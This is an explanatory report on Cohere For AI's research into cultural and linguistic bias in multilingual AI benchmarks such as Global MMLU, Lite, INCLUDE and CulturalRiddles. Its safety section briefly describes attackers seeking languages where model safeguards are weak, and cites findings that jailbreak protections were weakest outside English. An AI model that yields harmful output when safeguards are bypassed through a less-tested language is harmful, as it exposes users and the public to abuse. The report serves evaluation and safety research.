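# Cohere For AI's research on cultural and linguistic bias in AI evaluation

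## The lab and its argument against English-centred testing

Cohere For AI is the research lab of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The lab has been called Cohere Labs since April 2025. Some of its research examines how developers test these models in languages other than English. The lab argues that most tests are written in English or translated from it, and that scoring well on them depends heavily on Western knowledge. If so, the tests are a poor measure of how well a model serves the rest of the world.

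### The lab and the Aya project

Cohere Labs traces its origin to "for.ai", a research collaboration started in 2017 by a group of friends, classmates and engineers, where newcomers could work with experienced researchers. Two of its founders, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere. In June 2022 the company revived the name for a dedicated lab, Cohere For AI, which became Cohere Labs in 2025. The lab published studies of multilingual testing before and after the change, so it appears in the literature under both names.

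Sara Hooker, previously a research scientist at Google DeepMind, joined Cohere in 2022 to lead the lab. Marzieh Fadaee, a staff researcher there, took over in September 2025, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* (2025), and Hooker went on to launch a startup, Adaption Labs. Fadaee still held the post in September 2026, when the conference organiser World Summit AI published the interview *Multilingual AI's Longitude Problem* (2026). BetaKit describes the lab as Cohere's non-profit research division, but Cohere sells language models and the lab releases its own multilingual models, so the lab has some stake in which tests the field adopts.

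Those models come from Aya, a multi-year project to widen the range of languages that AI covers. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,000 independent collaborators in 119 countries. The first release included Aya 101, a model for 101 languages, and 513 million prompts and answers in 114 languages. Much of that text came from templates and machine translation. People wrote or curated a little over 200,000 entries in 65 languages, with volunteer "Language Ambassadors" leading the work in each.

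The network was fragile. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but withdrew as civil war broke out in Myanmar. The ambassador for Armenian also dropped out because of a conflict, and power cuts ended some video calls early. A more important limitation for research on culture is that in many languages a handful of people did most of the annotating. The French data, for example, may reflect France and neglect Québec or Senegal.

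A test in dozens of languages needs native readers of each language, and few labs had experience finding them. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) followed the same participatory model to build *Global MMLU*, a 42-language version of MMLU, a well-known English test. Community contributors corrected machine translations in eleven of the languages, including Amharic, Sinhala and Telugu. Peppin and colleagues list Global MMLU among Aya's outputs.

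### Benchmarks, translations and resources

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which developers use to score and compare AI models. This dispute centres on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The questions come from English-language sources, and some subjects, such as US history, are plainly American.

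Translated MMLU means any version that puts those questions into another language without changing their content. According to Singh and colleagues, the most widely adopted version covered 26 languages and was translated by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. OpenAI later released a version in 14 languages by professional translators. Even competent translation tends to leave some translationese, wording that a native speaker can follow but would not have chosen. Machine translation may leave more of it, along with mistakes.

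Researchers also sort languages by how much digital text and labelled data exists for training and testing models. Of the 42 languages in Global MMLU, 18 are classed as high-resource, including English, Chinese, Arabic, Czech and Swedish. Another 11, including Korean and Bengali, are mid-resource, and 13, including Swahili, Yoruba and Telugu, are low-resource. The amount of data does not closely follow the number of speakers, as Telugu has several times as many speakers as Swedish. Peppin and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the history of who had technology and money. They add that computing power is often scarce in the same places as data, so even testing an existing model is a serious expense in parts of Africa and Southeast Asia.

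### Two different faults

Bias in a multilingual test can be cultural, which comes from what a question asks, or linguistic, which comes from how well its wording translates. Discussions of bias often fail to distinguish the two, but a question can have either one without the other.

A flawless Yoruba translation of "Which amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech?" is still a question about American law. A model could write beautiful Yoruba and answer anything about the Nigerian constitution, and still get this question wrong.

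Mistranslation can spoil even a question that doesn't depend on culture, such as "How many odd numbers lie between 10 and 20?" If the translator picks a word for "odd" that means "strange", the question no longer has an answer, but the answer key still lists five. A model's failure on that question is not evidence about its mathematics or its grasp of the language.

A better translator would fix the arithmetic question but not the constitutional one. The two faults can also compound each other. Singh and colleagues suspect that questions full of local references are especially sensitive to translation quality.

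A test can also be culturally biased because of what it leaves out. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A health test translated from English into an Indian language might contain no biased questions and still omit what Indian users want to know about symptoms and care. They report no experiment to support this illustration, but the point is a good one. Labelling a test's existing questions cannot expose such a gap. People who know the place need to write new questions, which is the argument for locally written tests.

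### The argument in premises

Singh and colleagues make the lab's case in the introduction to *Global MMLU*. It breaks down into four premises and a conclusion:

1. People all over the world use generative AI models, in many languages.
2. Developers test those models mainly on English benchmarks or on translations of them.
3. A translation keeps the cultural assumptions of the original and adds errors of its own.
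4. Developers improve what the benchmarks measure.
5. So benchmark scores misjudge the progress that models have made in other languages and cultures.

All four premises are at least partly empirical, but the evidence for them is uneven. Nobody disputes that the models are used worldwide. The dominance of English in testing can be checked by counting, and the counts so far support the lab's claim. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only a single benchmark.

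A faithful translation keeps the original's assumptions almost by definition, since a question about US law is still about US law in any language. How many such questions a test contains has to be measured, and the lab's annotators judged that 28% of MMLU requires cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Translation errors can also be counted, but the count depends on the translator and the language, and it will date quickly. GPT-3.5, for example, is long obsolete as a translator. Better machine translation will reduce these errors over time, but it won't change how many questions depend on cultural knowledge.

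The premise about developers' behaviour has the least support. Singh and colleagues warn that companies that tune their models to translated MMLU may fit them to its cultural slant, but they did not test whether any company had done so. In the World Summit AI interview, Fadaee discusses Tiny Aya, a family of small models for more than 70 languages that the lab released in February 2026. Fadaee says that chasing a single average score would have pushed the team to over-sample the few languages that benchmarks reward. This is believable, but it is the account of only one lab, and that lab did not give in to the pressure.

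The conclusion also depends on a view of what a global test ought to contain, which measurement can't supply. Saying that scores "misjudge" a model means that they miss what its users need. US history is a fair topic for a student in Hyderabad who is applying to American universities, but probably not for most other Telugu speakers. The lab assumes that a benchmark recognised worldwide should not rely on the knowledge of one region. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about fairness and usefulness, and someone who only wanted to compare models on identical material could reject it without disputing any of the figures.

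The lab supports some uses of translation, but objects to relying on translated tests alone or before a native speaker has checked them. Peppin and colleagues point out that asking the same questions in every language holds topic and difficulty constant, which a collection of local exams cannot do. They also say that for training data in rare languages, the extra volume from translation outweighs the loss of quality. Fadaee likewise calls machine-translated data a good starting point for a small team.

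### The safety version

*The Multilingual Divide* extends the same reasoning from knowledge to harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests, and do most of that training and testing in English. Models may therefore refuse less reliably in other languages, and a company that tests only in English will not find out. Peppin and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse, in which someone looks for a language with weak safeguards, from accidental exposure, in which an ordinary user encounters harmful output by writing in their own language.

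Peppin and colleagues draw mostly on other people's experiments for evidence. In the clearest example, a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4 gave harmful and irrelevant answers more often in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current models. Peppin and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models and use models to grade the results. Both practices work worst where models are already weak, so the gap may widen unnoticed. The lab examined the grading problem by testing reward models, which score other models' answers, in 23 languages.

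Translation errors can raise a model's score on a safety test, whereas in an exam they usually lower it. A harmful prompt can lose its harmful meaning in translation, and a model that then replies innocuously looks safer than it is. Culture also matters, because some content is offensive or dangerous only in the context of a particular history. For a separate Aya dataset, paid native speakers of eight languages wrote their own prompts and labelled each harm as "global" or "local".

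The gap does not look inevitable. When the lab built Aya 101, it trained the model on a teacher model's safe replies in multiple languages, and human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78–89%. Peppin and colleagues ask governments to fund both translated and local tests and to provide computing power for multilingual safety research. They also want developers to state which languages a model supports and how it performs in each, which is not yet standard practice.

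### How far others agree

In 2025 Peppin and colleagues complained that the main international safety efforts barely mentioned language, a criticism that is now out of date. Their examples included the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed, and the EU's AI Act.

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on testing whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The brief accepts most of the lab's premises. It states that tests for these dangers are concentrated in English, and that translated benchmarks introduce translationese and shifts of meaning and may miss harms that have no English counterpart. It recommends tests written by native speakers and separates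 weaknesses that come from language from those that come from culture. Its footnotes cite none of the lab's studies, which suggests that the industry reached these views at least partly independently of the lab.

The brief also argues that an English-only test could understate what a model can reveal, because some technical knowledge circulates mainly in other languages. Peppin and colleagues do not make this argument. The brief leaves open whether safeguard failures outside English come from the model itself or from the separate filters a company places around it. Testers would have to examine each to find out.

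Its best evidence comes from a joint exercise under Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with partners including Japan, Kenya and the EU. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Protections against deliberate attempts to get round a model's rules were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. Automated grades also differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese, unlike Telugu, is a high-resource language, so plentiful data did not guarantee reliable grading.

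In *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026), Ashley Casovan of the privacy association IAPP recalls hearing languages come up in almost every session of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. At the summit, a group of developers announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the developers, along with Cohere and several Indian firms. One of the two pledges concerns testing across languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that signatories are to work with governments on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages.

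The pledge is voluntary. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped for binding agreements later. Bhatia and colleagues call the pledge a massive step forward but fear a box-checking exercise, and they want independent evaluators and published results. Their worry has some basis, since the terms let each company choose its own tools and methods. A developer could apparently run its English tests through a translator and say it had taken part, although the lab objects to this practice. The companion pledge, on publishing data about how people use AI, came with a deadline of the next summit, but the pledge on languages has no deadline in The Asia Group's account.

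## MMLU questions that depend on cultural knowledge

Translating a test doesn't remove the need for cultural knowledge, so the lab's case depends on how many MMLU questions require it. To estimate this, Singh and colleagues recruited 200 people, some paid professionals and the rest community volunteers, to read a sample of the questions. They released the results with Global MMLU in December 2024 and published the work in 2025 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Their count is fairly well supported, but the evidence for their claim about how these questions affect model rankings is much weaker.

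### How people labelled the questions

The sample contains 50 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. Three to ten annotators read each question in the original English and decided whether answering it correctly required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. They chose the relevant culture or region from a menu.

Cultural knowledge includes customs, beliefs, values and art, such as the meaning of the coloured powder at the Hindu festival of Holi. Geographic knowledge means facts tied to a region, including its laws and history, such as the California Gold Rush. Dialect knowledge means regional English, such as "boot" for the trunk of a car. Singh and colleagues included these examples in their guidance for annotators, along with things that do not count, such as gravity, the rules of football and the definition of a peninsula.

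The guidance was broad in places. It treated philosophical concepts, including logical fallacies, as cultural and imperial units as geographic. It gave a Creative Commons licence as an example of regional knowledge, although people use those licences worldwide. Stricter guidance would probably have led to fewer questions being counted as dependent on cultural knowledge.

The sensitive questions include one on how an implied warranty arises under the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of US commercial law, and one on the name of a stone-tool tradition found in the Arctic. The agnostic questions include one on why blood tests for micronutrients can mislead when a patient has an infection. Another describes a factory that stops its production line if the diameter of its ball bearings strays too far from 1.25 centimetres, and the task is to identify the consequence of a Type II error. If the diameter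 had been in inches, the guidance would have given annotators a reason to label that question sensitive, though the statistics would be the same.

Moral Scenarios is harder to classify. This MMLU subject asks whether people in short scenarios have done something clearly wrong, and all 50 sampled questions are labelled sensitive because the instruction specifies moral standards in the US. Singh and colleagues accept that some morals may be universal, but argue that these questions are geared to Western culture. The instruction is, but a model needs little knowledge of American culture to judge that a theft is wrong. Relabelling all 50 as agnostic would only lower the share of sampled questions labelled sensitive from 28% to 26%.

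Moral Scenarios also had the lowest chance-corrected agreement between annotators. Such scores can be low even when annotators mostly agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. In *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled each of 100 Danish questions in a similar way. All three agreed on 84 questions, but the chance-corrected score was only 0.25 out of 1 because almost every vote was "sensitive". The same effect may explain why US History, which is plainly American, is also among the subjects with disagreement.

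A question counts as sensitive if at least half of its annotators say so, so a tie is enough. Thellmann and colleagues examined the votes behind Global MMLU Lite, a smaller set with 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions. Annotators were unanimous on only 36% of the 400 questions. On 62 questions, "none" tied with one of the three kinds of knowledge, so all 62 count as sensitive. Ties therefore raise the count, but probably not by much across the full sample. About 25% of the 12,651 individual votes in that sample named some kind of knowledge, which is close to the 28% of questions that count as sensitive.

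The count also depends on who labels the questions. When Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label Lite questions, it missed 38% of those that people had called sensitive. By contrast, *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, reports that GPT-4o flagged many more of its questions than human experts did. The 28% figure came from one group using fairly generous guidance, and another group could reasonably arrive at a different one.

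### What the 28% counts

The annotators' votes made 792 of the 2,850 questions sensitive. The share varies enormously by subject:

| Category | Questions read | Sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Other (general knowledge) | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medical | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| STEM | 950 | 23 | 2% |
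| All | 2,850 | 792 | 28% |

Singh and colleagues write that 30 STEM questions, or about 3%, are culturally sensitive, but their table lists 23, and the categories add up to 792 only with the table's figure.

Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, followed by South Asian culture with 4%. African culture had 1.1%, or about four questions in the sample. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region tags and Europe for 20.4%, which add up to the 84.9% in the abstract. About nine in ten of the North American tags were for the United States.

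Singh and colleagues write at one point that 28% of the questions require knowledge of Western cultures, but their own breakdown gives a lower figure. About 45% of the sensitive questions carry a culture tag, alone or with others. If 86.5% of those are Western, that makes roughly 307 questions, or 11% of the sample. Questions with only a geographic tag, for North America or Europe, add another 13%, bringing the total to about 24% on a broad definition of "Western". This arithmetic is approximate because the published percentages leave out questions with more than one culture or region.

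The sampling, on the other hand, probably makes the 28% figure too low. The sample has 50 questions from every subject, but in the full MMLU, professional law has 1,534 questions while many subjects have about 100. The humanities make up about a third of MMLU but only 23% of the sample. Weighting the rates in the table by the real size of each category gives a share of roughly 35%. This crude estimate suggests that cultural knowledge matters more to an ordinary MMLU score than the 28% figure implies.

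The lab copied the English labels to the other 41 languages, so the culturally sensitive set has the same questions in every language. A model that does well on it in Swahili has mostly shown that it can answer questions about the United States in Swahili, and its score is almost no evidence of what it knows about East Africa. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in 13 languages, sensibly avoids this problem by taking its culturally agnostic questions from Global MMLU and its culture-specific ones from regional benchmarks.

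### Do cultural questions change the rankings?

Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four of Cohere's own. In each language, they ranked the models by their scores on the whole annotated sample, then counted how many changed rank when they scored only the agnostic questions or only the sensitive ones. On average, 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. In Italian, Japanese and Portuguese, no model changed rank on the agnostic questions, but at least seven did on the sensitive ones.

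Most of the moves were small. The places gained or lost by all 14 models add up to 3.7 on the agnostic questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones, so the average model moved only half a place even on the sensitive questions. A total of 7.3 means that roughly four to seven of the 91 pairs of models swapped order.

Singh and colleagues' comparison cannot establish their conclusion that cultural sensitivity has a significant effect on rankings, because the agnostic questions make up 72% of the reference sample. If a model scores *A* on the agnostic questions and *S* on the sensitive ones, its overall score is 0.72*A* + 0.28*S*. The agnostic score then differs from the overall score by 0.28 × (*A* − *S*), and the sensitive score differs from it by 0.72 × (*A* − *S*), which is 2.6 times as much. Even 792 randomly chosen questions would have shifted the rankings more than the remaining 2,058. The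 comparison lacks a control that measures how many models change rank on random draws of 792 questions.

Scores on the sensitive set also vary more by chance because it is smaller. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points on 792 questions and 1.1 on 2,058, so two models a point apart can easily swap ranks by chance.

The subject mix may matter more than either of these. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive set and 10% of the agnostic set, while STEM questions make up 3% of the sensitive set and 45% of the agnostic set. Models in 2024 did worse on STEM, so they scored higher on the sensitive set. The large open models averaged 66.8% on the sensitive set and 61.6% on the agnostic set. A model that was weak at mathematics but strong at history would therefore rank higher on the sensitive set, even if it knew little about other cultures.

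Cohere's Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rank higher on the sensitive set. Qwen 2.5 7B, from a Chinese model family known for its strength in mathematics, fell three places in French, German and Spanish. Cohere's models may have had better cultural knowledge, but the set's mix of subjects could also explain the pattern. Cohere has an interest in a measure on which its own models do well, but the labelling gave it no obvious way to favour them, because annotators judged questions rather than models' answers.

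Thellmann and colleagues ran a fairer version of the comparison in 2026. They tested 29 open models on the annotated questions in English and five Nordic and Baltic languages, using equal-sized sets with 741 questions of each kind in most languages. They ranked the models on each set and compared the two rankings directly, without the overlapping reference. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. At least 95% of model pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

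That is strong evidence against a large effect in these languages. It doesn't show what happens in Hindi or Yoruba, where models may differ more in how much they know about the West. The models also ranged from under one billion parameters to more than 100 billion, and such different models are easy to rank on almost any test. Singh and colleagues compared models closer in ability, so small differences were more likely to show. Even so, perhaps 4–8% of pairs reversed in their study, which is not far from the result here, and the two studies differ more in how they describe the rankings than in how much the rankings changed.

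### Global MMLU Lite

Global MMLU Lite partly addresses the uneven split of culturally sensitive and agnostic questions across subjects. Singh and colleagues built it from the annotated sample in 15 languages, including English, in which people had translated or corrected all the questions. They dropped 14 subjects that had only sensitive or only agnostic questions. They took five questions of each kind from most of the remaining subjects, but one of each from subjects such as anatomy, which had a single sensitive question. They added questions from general knowledge and a few business and medical subjects to fill out those categories.

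With subjects roughly matched, the result reversed, and models scored lower on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones. Their scores also varied more between languages. This is better evidence than the ranking test that the labels identify something difficult, because an excess of easy humanities questions no longer hides that difficulty. The lower scores could still come from ignorance of a culture or from poor translation.

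Singh and colleagues report that model rankings on Lite still changed more on the culturally sensitive half, especially in low-resource languages. But they compared only seven models, and some rankings also changed a lot on the culturally agnostic half. SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, rose three places there in both Hindi and Yoruba.

With 200 questions, Lite can reveal a large weakness or a consistent gap across many models, but it can't settle whether one good model has better cultural knowledge than another. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a model's score in one language is uncertain by about 7 points either way. The gap between its sensitive and agnostic scores is uncertain by nearly 10 points either way. Averaging over 15 languages reduces this uncertainty less than it would if each language had different questions.

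The lab recommends that developers report the sensitive and agnostic scores separately. This is good advice even if the ranking claim is wrong, as *The Art of Asking* (2025) illustrates. It tests models trained on synthetic data from different kinds of prompts, using 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions in English, German and Spanish. The model trained on translated prompts scored 67.7% on agnostic questions and 60.5% on sensitive ones. With culturally adapted prompts, the scores were 70.0% and 67.0%. A single average would have shown an improvement of about 4 points and hidden that most of it came from the sensitive questions.

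### Use and scores in 2026

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) uses the split to study how consistent models' answers are. It tests nine audio language models on Lite's questions while varying the speaker's accent and gender and the order of the answer options. The models' answers were less consistent on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others, and the gap was largest when the options were reordered. Since the order of the options has nothing to do with culture, the models probably already had lower confidence in their answers to the sensitive questions.

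Singh and colleagues have since added six more languages to Lite in a third version. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranks current models on Lite in its *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*. In May 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 93.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 92.2%. The headline figure is one average across all languages, not the pair of scores that Cohere For AI recommends.

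None of the 14 models in the 2024 ranking test is close to current, and developers have released stronger models since May. The one-point gap between first and third place in the May list amounts to about four questions per language on a 400-question test. The leading model missed only about 27 questions per language, so a few wrong answer keys or bad translations could decide the order of the top models.

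## Translated tests and locally written tests

Global MMLU is more likely to contain bad translations in some languages than in others, because Singh and colleagues did not produce all 41 translations in the same way. They ran MMLU through Google Translate, had people correct some of the output, and for ten languages used human translations that OpenAI had already released.

### How the lab translated MMLU

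| Method | Languages | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate with professional edits | Arabic, French, Hindi, Spanish | 4 |
| OpenAI's professional translations | Bengali, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Swahili, Yoruba | 10 |
| Google Translate with volunteer edits | Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese | 11 |
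| Google Translate only | Dutch, Filipino, Greek, Hausa, Hebrew, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Lithuanian, Malagasy, Nepali, Nyanja, Polish, Serbian, Shona, Somali, Swedish | 16 |

Singh and colleagues count the 14 languages in the top two rows as professionally translated. Machine translation tends to be weakest for low-resource languages, yet eight of the 13 low-resource languages have only machine translation without human checking, compared with three of the 18 high-resource ones.

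The lab chose Google Translate over a language model because models tend to favour text they generated, which could have skewed the scores. Singh and colleagues also compared translations by Google and GPT-3.5 with OpenAI's human translations. Google's wording was closer to the human versions in every subject.

Editors saw each machine translation next to the English original and either accepted it or rewrote it. Singh and colleagues report 7,565 edits, or 36.9% of the samples reviewed, though slightly different figures in an appendix give a share of about a third. Many edits only made the text more fluent, so probably far fewer translations had a mistake that could change the answer.

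The edits covered a small part of the benchmark. Of the 14,042 questions in each language, professionals edited an average of 789 (5.6%) and volunteers 362 (2.6%). A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to count as community-translated, and in some languages one or two people did most of the editing. Anyone who runs the full test in Sinhala or Telugu is probably using mostly unedited Google Translate output, which is less of a risk with Global MMLU Lite.

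### Human and machine translations compared

Singh and colleagues tested whether the kind of translation affects scores by giving models human and machine translations of the culturally sensitive questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. In French, models generally did better on the human translation. In Korean, the gap narrowed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 32B, while Cohere's Command R+ and Aya Expanse 32B still did better on the human translation. In Yoruba, however, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better on the machine translation, and Command R+ and Qwen did slightly better.

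Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn low-resource languages mostly from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles their training data. They did not test this explanation, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training data that would settle it. Other explanations fit the result too. Machine translation often stays close to English phrasing, which might help a model with weak Yoruba work out the original question. The human translations could also contain mistakes, which Yoruba speakers could check for by grading both versions.

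The comparison also mixes two kinds of human translation. The French version is an edited Google translation, while the Korean and Yoruba versions are separate translations from OpenAI. The two French texts therefore probably share much of their wording, but the two Yoruba texts may share little. Because the comparison has only one language at each resource level, it's impossible to tell how much of the pattern comes from this difference.

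Aya Expanse 32B did about equally well on both Yoruba versions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to its strong support for low-resource languages. But Yoruba is not among the 23 languages their appendix lists for the model. A model with very little ability in Yoruba would also get similar scores on both versions.

Older evidence indicates that translated text can make a test easier. In *Déjà Vu*, a joint paper by the lab and Google, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from decades of testing translation software. Researchers found that systems did better when the sentences to be translated were themselves translations, which even led to false claims that software had matched human translators. Testers of language models risk the same mistake. Of the 21 multilingual benchmarks for generated text that Kreutzer and colleagues list, only four come directly from the languages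 being tested.

They tested this with 250 prompts that people had written in each of five languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish). They translated each prompt into another language and back, using four translators. Two small models, Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, then answered the original and translated prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer. On the original prompts, the share Aya Expanse won was 18 percentage points higher than the share it lost.

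Kreutzer and colleagues report that translation raised this lead to 32 points on average. That figure matches the result from only one of the four translators, Aya Expanse 32B, a larger version of one of the two competing models. The lead grew by 6 points with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, by 5 with Cohere's Command A and by 2 with Google Translate.

Translation quality does not fully explain these differences. NLLB's translations had the lowest quality score, yet they shifted the result less than half as much as those of Aya Expanse 32B. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya Expanse 8B performs better on translated prompts because it was trained on such text. It may also perform well on text phrased by a closely related model. Both explanations support the lab's decision not to translate MMLU with a language model. The small shift with Google Translate is reassuring, but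 all five languages tested are high-resource.

Kreutzer and colleagues recommend prompts originally written in the target language. When testers have to translate, they recommend choosing the best system for the job, having people edit the output and publishing a measure of the translation's quality. Translation quality also affects how well reward models judge answers.

### An audit of European translations

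*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) is a larger check from outside Cohere. It uses automatic tools to audit EU20, a set of five English benchmarks, including MMLU, that researchers translated into 20 European languages with the DeepL translation service. Thellmann also led the work that produced EU20, so the audit is not independent of the benchmark.

Some of the faults were mechanical. In HellaSwag, a test in which models pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, 3.3% of the questions had empty answer options in at least one language, probably because DeepL did poorly on options that were sentence fragments. In MMLU, only about 0.2% of the translated questions had missing content.

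Thellmann and colleagues then used xCOMET, a model that estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The median scores for each language ranged from 0.97 to 0.98 on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 0.83 to 0.94 on MMLU, and from 0.42 to 0.65 on HellaSwag. The scores thus depended more on the kind of text than on the language, and longer texts tended to score lower. German, Danish and Swedish scored highest overall and Latvian scored lowest.

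DeepL's MMLU translations also scored higher than ChatGPT's in all ten languages compared, by 0.01 to 0.09. This is further evidence against the older ChatGPT translation that many developers adopted. But xCOMET doesn't measure whether an answer key is still correct after translation. EU20 contains no African or Asian languages, so the fairly good MMLU scores can't be extended to Yoruba or Sinhala.

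### Questions from the place itself

Better translation can't make MMLU's questions less American, so the lab has also helped build tests from questions written in the relevant language and region.

For *INCLUDE* (2024), Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions from local exams in 44 languages, including school exams and tests for professional and driving licences. GPT-4o did best, answering about 77% of the main test set correctly, and accuracy varied considerably between languages.

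A benchmark can have few questions in a single language. Kreutzer and colleagues tested three models on INCLUDE's German questions with three wordings of the instructions, and each wording produced a different ranking. The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 139 questions. Llama 3.1 8B beat Aya Expanse 8B by about six questions with one wording and lost by one with another, so the results can't show which model knows more about Germany.

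*Kaleidoscope* (Salazar and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to images. It has 20,911 multiple-choice exam questions in 18 languages, and more than half of the questions require interpreting a picture, such as a graph or diagram. The models tested did poorly in low-resource languages and on the more complex questions with images.

Local exams suit a place better than translated tests do, but they cover only what examiners choose to ask, and much of school science is the same everywhere. CulturalRiddles, which the lab's community released in October 2026, is less tied to school subjects. It grew out of a pilot with 100 Hungarian riddles. Cohere Labs Community's *Tongueless Lions and Hallucinating Machines* explains the idea with the stone lions on Budapest's Chain Bridge. According to a legend familiar to people who grew up in Hungary, the sculptor forgot to give them tongues.

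For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited 167 native speakers, who wrote the full benchmark of 6,191 riddles for 62 communities in 45 countries and 51 languages. One German riddle asks for the name of the German 9/11. The solver has to read the date the German way, as 9 November, and then remember that Germans call it *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate". Asking directly what Germans call 9 November would test only the second step.

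The models had to write their own answers. Native speakers graded 68,067 distinct answers, and fixed rules and two AI judges scored most of the rest. Accepting only exact matches with the answer key would have missed many valid answers and changed the rankings. The best of 28 model configurations solved 79.4% of the riddles. None solved more than 22% of the riddles from the communities that speak Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or Mongondow, a language of Indonesia.

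To find out how much of this gap comes from language, Nguyen and colleagues translated riddles from five of the hardest communities into English. The translations closed only about a fifth of the gap to high-resource communities. Missing knowledge is probably the larger problem, but the experiment may understate the role of language, because English translations can lose clues that a solver needs.

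The riddles may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues asked for tricky questions, and most communities had only one or two writers, so some of Lumasaba's low score could come from a writer who was unusually good at writing them. Comparing models with human solvers helps to show whether a low score reflects hard riddles or a weakness in the models. On BanglaRiddleEval, an earlier set of 1,244 traditional Bangla riddles, people got 83% right and the best model about 56%.

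### Comparing languages and comparing models

Uneven difficulty affects every collection of local tests. If a model gets 80% on French exam questions and 60% on Kyrgyz ones, its Kyrgyz may be weaker, or the Kyrgyz exams may be harder or include more law and less biology. On a translated test the underlying questions are identical, so a 20-point gap must come from the model's grasp of the language or from the translation, which the Yoruba result shows can't be ignored.

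Translated tests are therefore better for finding the languages in which a given model is weak, while local tests are better for choosing between models in one language, because every model is tested on the same locally relevant questions. For example, someone choosing a model for schools in Kyrgyzstan has little need to compare its results with those in French.

*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) is designed to combine some of the advantages of translated and locally written tests. Contributors filled in question templates for 20 countries, with matching versions in English and the local language. The templates keep the form of the reasoning similar while the content changes, and the English version helps separate a model's knowledge from its language ability. However, contributors can ask only what the templates allow.

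*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, gives local writers more freedom. A group of 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote it by hand in 116 language varieties. In the part where each language has its own questions, more than half of the examples refer to local foods, customs or other cultural details. That part measures local knowledge better than a translated test would, but its scores are harder to compare across languages.

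### More languages without more cultures

Adding languages to a model's training data does not necessarily teach it much about more cultures. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examined this by using Cohere's Command A model to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets for whether they had cultural content, their subject, the task and any place they concerned. Separate software identified the language.

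Developers first train a model on huge amounts of web text, which is called pretraining. They then train it on examples of instructions, on people's or models' preferences between answers, and often on worked reasoning problems. Sahu and colleagues tagged one widely used dataset from each stage:

| Stage | Dataset | Samples tagged | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65% |
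| Instructions | Dolci Instruct | 1.5 million | 12% |
| Preferences | UltraFeedback | 62,000 | 18% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

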